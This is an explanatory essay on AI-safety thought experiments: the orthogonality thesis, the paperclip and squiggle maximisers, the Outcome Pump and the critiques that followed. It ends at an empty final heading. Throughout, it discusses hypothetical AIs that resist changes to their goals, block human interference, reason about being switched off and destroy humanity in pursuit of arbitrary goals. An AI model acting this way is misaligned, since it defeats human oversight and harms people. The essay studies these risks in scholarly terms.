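# Why thought experiments about maximally powerful intelligence are used to show how AI motives can differ from human ones

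## Intelligence, motives and the use of extreme examples

Thought experiments about extremely intelligent machines are standard in writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them concern whether a very intelligent machine would want what an intelligent person wants. Here, a system "wants" whatever it reliably works towards, whether or not it feels anything. Much of the discussion goes back to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group. Many of their examples feature a superintelligence, which *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it can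 only play chess.

Both authors argue that a machine could surpass everyone at getting things done and still pursue ends that no person would care about. To make this plausible, they have to distinguish how well a system achieves its goals from what those goals are, and they need terms for that distinction.

### The basic terms

"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this literature. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A plainer word is *capability*, meaning how well a system achieves whatever goals it has across many situations. A taxi driver who can reach any address in any city is a highly capable driver, but we can't infer from this where she would like to go.

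Bostrom defines intelligence as the ability to plan, which does not require sensible goals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on whether it is, because the man could still plan faultlessly around his Tuesdays.

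An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only because it helps achieve a final goal. For example, someone may play the piano for pleasure but file a tax return only to avoid a penalty.

A *utility function* is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose a family rates a dry picnic at 10, a wet picnic at 0 and an afternoon at the cinema at 6. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the picnic has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is higher than the cinema's 6. If the chance is 50 per cent, the picnic's expected utility is only 5, so the cinema is the better choice. A *maximiser* is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility (or the highest expected reward, if it receives the numbers as feedback). A family that decided everything by this sum would be a maximiser, but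 real families sometimes go to the cinema on a fine day because somebody is tired.

An *idealised agent* is an imagined agent without some limit that real agents have, such as the textbook shopper who knows every price in town and never miscalculates. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, here mainly motives, to something without grounds. Bostrom's everyday example is a driver who complains that the car didn't want to start.

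### Thought experiments and limiting cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) describes the usual procedure as imagining a situation, letting it run or doing something to it, seeing what happens and drawing a conclusion. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear at the edge of the universe. If the spear flies through, there is no edge there; if it bounces back, something beyond must have stopped it. He concluded that space is infinite. The example also shows how the procedure can go wrong. Lucretius had not considered that three-dimensional space could, like a circle, be finite but have no edge.

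Some thought experiments separate ideas that people have treated as one. In Judith Thomson's 1971 example, the reader wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist who will die unless the two stay connected for nine months. Many readers accept that the violinist has a right to life but deny that they must stay, and so distinguish a right to life from a right to whatever sustains it. Other thought experiments refute a claim that something is impossible by describing a case in which it happens. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls these "necessity refuters".

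Thought experiments about maximally powerful AIs separate capability from goals. They challenge the claim that a sufficiently intelligent being *must* come to care about things like fairness or its own dignity. One coherent description of an intelligent being that does not care about them is enough to refute that claim. But the description shows only that such a being is possible, and readers can be mistaken in thinking it coherent.

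Physicists have long used extreme cases. A ball rolling along a real table slows down and stops, but watching it does not reveal whether moving bodies stop on their own or the table stops them. The ball rolls further on a smoother table. In a passage reproduced in the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles*, Galileo asks the reader to imagine a particle on a horizontal plane without friction, and says that it will move uniformly and forever, provided the plane has no end. No such plane exists, but imagining one separates the body's own motion from the effect of friction, and shows that real tables cause the slowing.

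Thought experiments about AI increase capability for much the same reason that Galileo reduced friction, which is to remove a factor that obscures the one being studied. When a weak system does harm, it may have had the wrong goal, or it may have had a good goal and made a mistake. A footnote in Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length study of how to build benevolent machines, describes a traffic-control system that treats congestion as bad in itself. Such a system might start running over pedestrians to raise speeds. An ordinary system could do this because it didn't know what a collision does to a person. But if the system foresees every collision, knows more about human bodies than any doctor, and still runs people over, stupidity no longer explains the harm. The remaining explanation is that its goal takes no account of pedestrians.

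Many of these examples contain a second, less obvious idealisation, which is that the agent has a single, perfectly clear goal. This lets the reader trace everything the agent does back to that goal. It also makes the agent very different from any person, and perhaps from any machine that people would build.

Conclusions about an ideal case carry over to real ones only if real systems behave more like the ideal as they get closer to it, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* attributes to the philosopher Ronald Laymon. Reducing friction towards zero meets this condition. Other limits do not, because the system at the limit does things that systems short of it never do. The standard examples come from the physics of phase transitions. Imagining a maximally powerful intelligence more vividly cannot show whether machines come to act more like the imagined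 agents as their capability grows.

Optimists and pessimists both make a mistake if they infer what an AI will do only from what it could do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, parodies this common inference with the argument that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The argument is missing a reason why the machine would want to make them. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in arguments that a powerful AI would wipe out humanity, or would develop life-saving medicines, when the only evidence is that it could.

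He then grants that his separation of capability from motive already describes a machine in human terms, and may not match how the machine works inside. He prefers to speak of an *optimisation process*, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possible outcomes. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict where the car will end up. One can reason about a very capable agent in the same way, provided one knows its goal.

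### Human motives

Contrasting AI motives with human ones requires a description of human motivation, and both authors base theirs on evolution. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that people have a complicated mental ecology of drives, desires, plans and ideals, which compete with one another and depend on the person's state. For example, someone who decides after lunch to eat less may feel differently before dinner. He added that there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and that people might not even have one.

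The remark limits an argument he had just made. He had argued that an agent with a definite top goal will not deliberately replace it, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. He exempted human beings, who may have no top goal. Even a person devoted to stamp collecting gets hungry, bored and lonely. So the maximiser differs from a person in the structure of its motives as well as in its goal.

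Yudkowsky's 2001 study examines one human motive, retaliation, in detail. When a man is punched in the nose, his blood races, his hands form fists and his stance changes before he has thought about it. A young AI might only register that a fist had hit its nose and that it should stand somewhere else next time. To decide to hit back, it would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that people hesitate to hit those who hit back, and that being punched less would serve its goals. Humans skip these steps because the instinct to retaliate evolved long before general intelligence did. In the AI, retaliation would be an instrumental goal, which it would drop whenever hitting back did more harm than good.

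Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that saw retaliation was useful would almost certainly decline to give itself an instinct to retaliate, if it judged the change by its existing goals. The instinct, he argues, would also fire where it does damage, and the gain in speed would be tiny, 0.01 per cent or perhaps 1 per cent, though these figures are guesses.

He treats selfishness in the same way. Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so human instincts and emotions revolve around a "me". An AI without that history need not have motives centred on itself. Unlike a saint who has renounced his own interests, such an AI would never have had any.

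All this assumes a machine that starts from something like a blank slate. Yudkowsky noted that an AI that had read internet archives would be an exception, because it would have come across thousands of hints that humans punch back. A fairly stupid AI might simply retrieve that response from the human literature it remembered.

### The warning against anthropomorphism

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives an evolutionary explanation for why people keep expecting machines to resemble humans. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human, and the quick way to predict another human is to imagine being in their place. People still do this with things that are not human, and they get no warning that the resulting predictions are worthless.

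As evidence he cites a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group was given the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the earth. They humanised the computer too, though significantly less than God. The result concerns location and attention, not motives, so it supports the warning about motives only by analogy.

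Yudkowsky illustrates how motives can differ with the covers of pulp science-fiction magazines, which used to show a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably took the woman to be attractive in herself, as if attractiveness were a property like height, and never considered what a giant insect would find attractive. If challenged, he might answer that an advanced alien would discover how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it, but a creature that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Some people make the same argument about AI when they accept that it might start out with strange goals but say it would surely be clever enough to see that ours are better.

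Bostrom retells the story in a 2012 paper and argues that an AI could be less human in its motives than the monster. An alien is presumably a product of evolution, so it would not be surprising if it had motives to do with food, air, temperature, injury, disease, predators and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal could conceivably be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to make paperclips. Bostrom generalises this into his orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of capability could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal.

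Bostrom and Yudkowsky both ask the reader to picture a space of all possible minds, in which humans occupy a small cluster. Bostrom writes that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had utterly different personalities only because our experience is limited to humans. Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason why human minds are so alike. If an adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each gene independently of the others, only (1/2)¹⁰ of people, or 1 in 1,024, will have the complete, working adaptation. Complex adaptations can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly everyone has the necessary genes, which is why joy, anger, fear and disgust appear in every known culture. AI designs have no common gene pool to keep them alike, so he suggests that any two of them might have less in common than a human and a petunia.

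### What a space of minds cannot show

Picturing a large space of possible minds works well against sweeping claims about them. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considers only minds that take a trillion bits or fewer to specify. A claim about all of these minds has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. He concludes that one should avoid saying that all minds, or no minds, do something.

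The picture of a space of possible minds is close to useless for predicting which minds people will build, because it contains no probabilities. Most strings of a trillion bits describe nothing capable of even simple planning, and engineers don't choose at random from the rest. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out in his own chapter that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly, yet engineers still make chips that multiply because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. The space also includes machines with thoroughly human motives. Bostrom gives the example of a detailed software copy of a human brain, which might inherit the motives of the original.

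The picture also doesn't measure how far apart two minds are. Bostrom places Arendt and Hill side by side because their neural architecture is similar, but he concedes in a footnote that differences that look small can matter a great deal to how a brain functions. Similarly, a machine without neurons could have aims close to ours despite being built very differently.

Bostrom says that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with a human-like set of values. This is a claim about engineering, and it needs evidence about how people build these systems. It is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal by hand, but much less obvious if the system learns its goals from examples of human behaviour.

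## The paperclip maximiser

In the best-known of these thought experiments, a superintelligence has one final goal, which is to maximise the number of paperclips. It turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips and the factories that make them. It kills people because they are made of matter it can use, not because it hates them.

Yudkowsky's short reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* defines the agent exactly, as one that takes whichever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips existing. Its utility function adds up how long each paperclip lasts, over the whole life of the universe. A thousand flimsy paperclips that rust away in a year are worth 1,000 paperclip-years, while a hundred sturdy ones that last twenty years are worth 2,000, so the agent makes the sturdy ones. The agent doesn't have to reason perfectly. It only has to prefer whichever of any two actions it has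 evaluated it expects to lead to more paperclips.

### Bostrom's two passages

Paperclips appear twice in Bostrom's 2003 paper, and he uses them for different purposes.

Paperclips first come up in Bostrom's list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies, under the point that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives". Humans are rarely willing slaves, he writes, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity, or one particular person, as its top goal and feel no desire to free itself. It also seems perfectly possible to him that its only goal would be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change this. The two examples address opposite mistakes that both come from assuming the machine would have human motives. Some people expect it to rebel because they would rebel in its place,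 and others expect it to have sensible aims because clever people often do.

Bostrom returns to the paperclips a few pages later, when he discusses what could go wrong. The creators of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves. Or well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing its goals and end up with a machine whose aim is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

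The passage on motives requires only that such a mind is possible, while the one on the design mistake requires much more, namely that real programmers could produce such a goal by accident and that nobody could stop the result. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that the first superintelligence might well have no rivals and could block any interference. He doesn't say what the programmers were trying to achieve, or how their work led to the paperclip goal. A reader who accepts that the machine is possible would still need evidence that the accident is likely.

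Neither passage mentions a paperclip manufacturer; later writers added one. In Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), for example, a paperclip company accidentally discovers how to build AI. This makes the story easier to follow, but it turns Bostrom's unexplained accident into an order that a machine carries out too literally.

Bostrom chose a trivial goal, and *Paperclip maximizer*, an older encyclopedia entry on the discussion site LessWrong, explains why such a goal is useful. Nobody is likely to build a machine with this goal, and paperclips seem to pose little danger and stir little emotion, unlike winning wars or curing cancer. If a machine built to win wars destroyed humanity, readers could blame the aggression in its goal. If a machine built to cure cancer destroyed humanity, many readers would have sympathised with it until the end. Paperclips are neither sinister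 nor noble, so the harm has to come from pursuing one thing without limit and caring about nothing else.

A drawback of the example is that wanting only paperclips makes the machine look stupid, and people find it hard to believe that anything so intelligent would have that goal.

### Who thought of it first

In his paper, Bostrom credits nobody for the example. In a podcast that MIRI transcribed as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky said that as far as he knew, he was the first to say "paperclips". He had mentioned a machine devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, on 11 March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference that began on 28 July that year. But academics write conference papers months in advance, and the two men knew each other's work, so the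 dates do not show who thought of the example first. In 2023 Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered writing.

The reference entry's attribution has changed too. Its revision history on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, shows that it credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

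### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom turned the passage on motives into the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with capability along the bottom and final goals up the side, every point is a possible agent, and the paperclip maximiser is far to the right.

The thesis covers "more or less" every combination because there are exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. A system might also need a minimum amount of processing power for its goals to guide its decisions, and without that it would hardly have goals at all. A clever mind that badly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay clever for long.

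Bostrom finds some support in the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. On this view, believing that jogging is healthy won't make a woman jog unless she also wants to be healthy. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know, including about ethics, without acquiring any new desires. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, the machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a person that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

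According to a footnote, the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. It does not imply that engineers who knew how to build a superintelligence would find it easy in practice to give it an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

Readers may forget that the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of capability and goal are possible, not which are likely, because statisticians also use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated. Any hair colour could go with any native language, but in Finland blond hair and Finnish go together very often. Similarly, every pairing of capability and goal might be possible even if the machines people actually build have a narrow range of goals.

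### The argument step by step

With the thesis in place, the argument that a paperclip maximiser would be dangerous runs as follows:

1. Capability is skill at finding means to ends.
2. This skill can serve any end, so more or less any level of capability could go with more or less any final goal.
3. A superintelligence whose only final goal is paperclips is therefore possible.
4. It would compare its options only by how many paperclips it expected from each.
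5. People, farms and cities use matter and energy that could go into paperclips.
6. It would therefore leave people alone only for as long as this led to more paperclips than any alternative.
7. If it became powerful enough that nobody could stop it, leaving people alone would no longer do so.

The conclusion is that high capability would not by itself make a machine safe.

Some of these steps are true by definition. For example, an agent that weighed paperclips against human lives would not be a paperclip maximiser. The last step is not true by definition, because it assumes that the machine has great power and a goal it can never finish. The argument could be sound even if nobody ever builds such a machine, and none of its steps gives a probability that someone will.

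### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) defends the orthogonality thesis at greater length. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be much less efficient would not remain capable, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. He excludes such cases and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. His argument moves in three steps from purely theoretical agents to machines that people might build.

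Armstrong starts with AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power. It pursues whatever reward it is set up to receive, so it can have any measurable goal. No physical machine could be AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving such an agent the task of designing a machine that could run in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If the design could succeed, such a machine can exist. Anyone who denies this has to name a goal that no efficient machine could ever have. They also have to say that a human society would fail to build a machine with that goal, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources, and that such a society could not achieve the goal itself. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

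Armstrong next considers machines about as capable as people. Human beings have been saints, serial killers, firefighters and "instinctive accountants", and he assumes that if we can build a human-level AI at all, we can give it any goal that some human has had. To go beyond human goals, one could start from the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries, and replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips". He admits that this is more speculative. Another method is to use threats. Someone with a gun to her head will fill in forms, walk dogs or push buttons in whatever order the gunman likes, as intelligently as before. A single AI could work the same way. A simple component would count paperclips and threaten to erase the rest of the system if there were too few, and a clever component whose goal was to survive would find ways to make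 more.

The last step is to show that even a superhuman machine could have paperclips as its goal. An opponent might object that all superintelligences would converge on a few goals, whatever their designers wanted. Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also describes an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. The AI would ask the Oracle which plan led to the most paperclips and then carry it out, so the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who claims this combination is impossible has to claim that the Oracle is impossible too. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions, and it would be odd if it could do this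 for some goals and not for others.

These arguments work well against the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral. They don't refute the more modest view that the machines people actually build will mostly have decent aims because their makers want them to. Armstrong does not claim to have proved the thesis for machines that we could build. He says it is relevant to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence is not enough to guarantee good goals.

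### The objection from moral insight

A natural objection is that a machine that understood physics, economics and Shakespeare would see that a universe of paperclips was not worth having. Bostrom seems to invite this objection in his 2003 paper, where he writes that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics consists of reasoning and weighing evidence. So a machine that turns everybody into paperclips might also be better at moral philosophy than any human.

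Bostrom's 2012 reply relies on his narrow definition of intelligence, which amounts to what philosophers call instrumental rationality. In this sense, a machine could plan as perfectly for paperclips as Parfit's man plans around his Tuesdays. Bostrom adds that even if there are objective moral facts, and anybody who fully understands them is moved to act on them, a machine could still be an excellent planner and lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. It would be just as dangerous to people whether or not it deserved to be called rational.

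The reply also explains how the machine could be good at ethics. An atheist can be an expert on canon law and tell a Catholic exactly what the Church forbids without feeling bound by its rules.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers what would happen if the maximiser stopped to reflect on whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would need a standard to compare the two goals, and its standard is how many paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always keep the old goal.

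In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would agree to give up its goal. Häggström imagines an even more powerful machine that kidnaps the maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal instead. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because doing so will result in more paperclips.

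The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not rise above its narrow view and discover a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along. He later conceded that this is a little circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of this kind, which is part of what his opponents deny.

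### Petersen's learning machine

Petersen, a philosopher, uses premises that Bostrom accepts to try to show that even a paperclip maximiser might turn out to be ethical. He begins with the difficulty of defining a paperclip. A definition would have to settle whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that it snaps at a touch, and whether it is still a paperclip when there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. Programmers could not answer all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was, and Petersen thinks this learning could lead it to ethics.

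Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal by making its goals and beliefs fit together better, without treating any of them as fixed. He offers this as a reply to the objection that a final goal can't be learned, because any standard the machine used to correct it would be its real final goal, and a change made without a standard would be arbitrary. People revise their goals this way all the time. Someone who wants a good holiday gradually works out whether that means Rome or a camping trip by considering their savings, their health and their partner's wishes, without consulting a higher goal.

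Petersen also challenges Bostrom's use of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. He borrows the character Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense schedules a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. She could hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but she would remember every detail of the plan and try to escape. Petersen concludes that she is not a perfect planner with one unusual preference. Bostrom says that a good planner tries to keep its final goals the same over time, but Hortense's seem to change at the start and end of every Tuesday.

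This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maximiser, whose goal is the same every day of the week. Petersen needs a further argument, which starts from the fact that software can copy itself. A machine that plans ahead will therefore find no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its work. It wants its successors to share its goals, and it sees that it is itself a successor of its designers, so it fills in the details of its goal from theirs. They wanted paperclips that hold paper together. Since there is also no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's, the machine ends up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen thinks this search plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

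The weakest part of the argument is the step from successors back to designers. A daughter can know exactly why her parents opened a shop and still want to be a dentist. The argument works only if the machine already cares about matching its designers' intentions, and knowing what they intended doesn't make it care.

Petersen is cautious about his conclusion, putting the chance that superintelligences would automatically be highly ethical at about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for goals so simple that the machine would not have to learn them. Somebody could perhaps define a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, and the goal of making more might be enough to drive a superintelligence. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

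### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the argument for danger uses "intelligence" to mean two different things. People who fear that a superintelligence would escape human control imagine what the paper calls general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. People who accept the orthogonality thesis imagine only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to as well, and might give up paperclips. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never give them up, but it is unclear how it could get out of control.

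Game-playing programs already play far better than any human, but they endanger nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the game. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to notice that it runs on electricity and that people can switch it off. Müller and Cannon think this requires the ability to consider the wider situation. But people who can consider the wider situation can also question why they are playing. An adult playing against a small child, for example, may decide to lose because the point was for both of them to enjoy the game.

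Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who warn of danger from AI assume that this program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. They also seem to assume that it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but rule out the third.

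Häggström replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and conclude that it is not. Whether it would conclude that killing everyone is bad depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "bad for winning at Go", then killing everyone is not bad, other things being equal. If it means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine will agree that killing everyone is bad but carry on, because its goal is to win at Go, not to follow the Ten Commandments. Häggström concludes that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence.

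He seems right about this. Thinking about the power supply and giving up Go both take the machine beyond the board, but only the first helps it win. Similarly, a burglar can take the neighbours and the dog into account without questioning whether he should steal. Müller and Cannon have a stronger point when they ask how a program built to optimise one thing would come to understand the rest of the world. The answer depends on how engineers build such systems, so a definition of intelligence cannot provide it. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

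Häggström points out that moral insight could still save humanity, but only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them makes the agent act on them. Philosophers disagree about each of these claims. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but he doesn't rule it out.

Even if they were all true, the result might not be good for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, of what would happen if maximising pleasure were objectively right. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure and a small part, such as the Milky Way, would be kept for humans.

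Armstrong suggested a middle position to Häggström, in which machines that reflect on their goals might settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on the goal they started with. The orthogonality thesis implies that such machines could end up with almost any goal, while the opposing view is that moral insight would always lead them to the same one. In the middle position, designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but their choices would still influence which goal a machine ended up with.

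### Pebbles and nests

Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) shows the objection being made by a species whose values the reader doesn't share. Their great passion is sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They cannot say what makes a heap correct, but the reader can work out that the number of pebbles must be prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. They argue about large heaps, because a heap of 91 can seem correct until somebody arranges it in seven rows of thirteen. When they discuss artificial intelligence, some of them are sure that a truly intelligent machine would build only correct heaps. The reader can see that such a machine might understand prime numbers perfectly and still have no interest in sorting pebbles.

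Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use a similar story in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The aliens in it care deeply about having a correct number of stones in their nests, again a prime number, and discuss whether intelligent beings elsewhere would care about it too.

These stories allow that moral questions can have right answers. The pebble-sorters can be wrong about whether 91 is prime and later learn the right answer. The stories assume that human morality works in the same way, so that there may be facts about what is kind or fair, but a mind could know them all and not care. This is close to Hume's view, and some philosophers reject it. Kant, as Müller and Cannon note, held that greater rationality brings both a better grasp of morality and a stronger motive to follow it. His followers can object that everybody has a reason not to be cruel, whereas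 Yudkowsky chose pebbles because nobody has a reason to care how many are in a heap.

The stories cannot settle that dispute, but they weaken one argument for the Kantian side. The argument relies on how obvious it seems that any intelligent being would care about right and wrong, and it seems just as obvious to the pebble-sorters that any intelligent being would care about heaps.

### From paperclips to squiggles

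LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny molecular squiggles shaped like paperclips. A historical note explains that many people thought the original example was about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips. On that reading, the lesson is that people might give an AI the wrong goal, which researchers call a failure of *outer alignment*. According to the note, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of *inner alignment*, in which people give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human.

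The distinction matters because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goal by hand. They adjust the system repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, and several different goals might produce the same behaviour. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting at the kerb may have learned to sit at kerbs, or to sit when its owner reaches for her pocket. The owner will find out which when she has no biscuits and does not reach for her pocket.

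The squiggles illustrate how far such a goal might be from anything people intended. Yudkowsky explained in a 2018 tweet that he was thinking of a machine whose utility function would seem randomly chosen to us. In this version of the story, nobody asks for paperclips, but tiny molecules shaped like them happen to be the most efficient way, gram for gram, to satisfy that function.

It is hard to tell whether inner alignment was the point in 2003. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message from that March mentions the paperclip machine only in passing. In his passage on the design mistake, Bostrom blames the programmers' design of the goal system, which sounds more like outer alignment. According to the revision history on the Alignment Forum, an editor first stated as fact that inner alignment was the original lesson. The current text only attributes that claim to Yudkowsky's later statements, and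 the record supports no more than that.

The squiggle story avoids one of Petersen's problems, since no programmer has to define a paperclip. The goal is whatever training happened to produce. But the story needs more evidence than the original. Bostrom's passage on motives required only that a machine with an absurd goal be possible, while the squiggle story requires that training could really produce one. A goal can differ from the intended one without being absurd, as with the dog that learned the wrong lesson but still wants biscuits.

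## The outcome pump, a wish-granting device without a mind

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device called the Outcome Pump, which steers events as forcefully as the paperclip maximiser but has no beliefs, plans or understanding. This makes it harder to picture as a person with an obsession. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. Someone who sets it to require heads and then tosses a coin will see heads, because the device undoes every future in which the coin lands tails. It cannot break the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before it occurs.

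In the story, the device's owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The device does not take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph of her head and shoulders, which its scanners use to find the rest of her. He then sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and blows the building apart, throwing her body high into the air and away from the centre.

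The device also has an Emergency Regret Button. Every setting makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, so the device is very unlikely to produce an outcome in which he does. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes him. His death keeps him from pressing the button as reliably as satisfaction with the outcome would have.

### Nobody to blame

The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't be spiteful or stupid like the genies in many stories about wishes that go wrong. It measured how far the son's mother was from the centre, with no understanding of what he wanted. It didn't plan the explosion, which was one of many possible events and remained after the resets removed nearly all the futures in which she stayed closer to the centre. The fault lies only in the setting, which selected for distance when the son wanted his mother to live.

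Readers can still slip into treating the device as a person. When a gas main explodes at the worst moment and a beam then lands on the one man who could object, it looks like malice, because in ordinary life someone has usually arranged coincidences like these.

Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that the Outcome Pump began as a plot device in a science-fiction story he had been trying to write. He had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and comparing both with this third process led him to the general notion of an optimisation process. He thought that even the word "goal" makes people imagine somebody who wants something. They then ask whether a machine would be wise enough to choose between goals, or would realise that its goals were not what its programmers meant. These questions make little sense about an Outcome Pump.

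A commenter, Roko, objected that not every mind is an optimisation process, citing his own. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not expected-utility maximisers. So the device shows that steering events doesn't require a mind, but not how closely any particular mind resembles the device.

Natural selection is a real process without a mind, and it also produces results that people don't foresee. Some early biologists expected that selection for small populations would lead animals to restrain their own breeding. Yudkowsky reports that when experimenters applied such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe for the same reason. A person who heard it might refuse to help, but wouldn't think of blowing up the building.

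### Weak and strong selection

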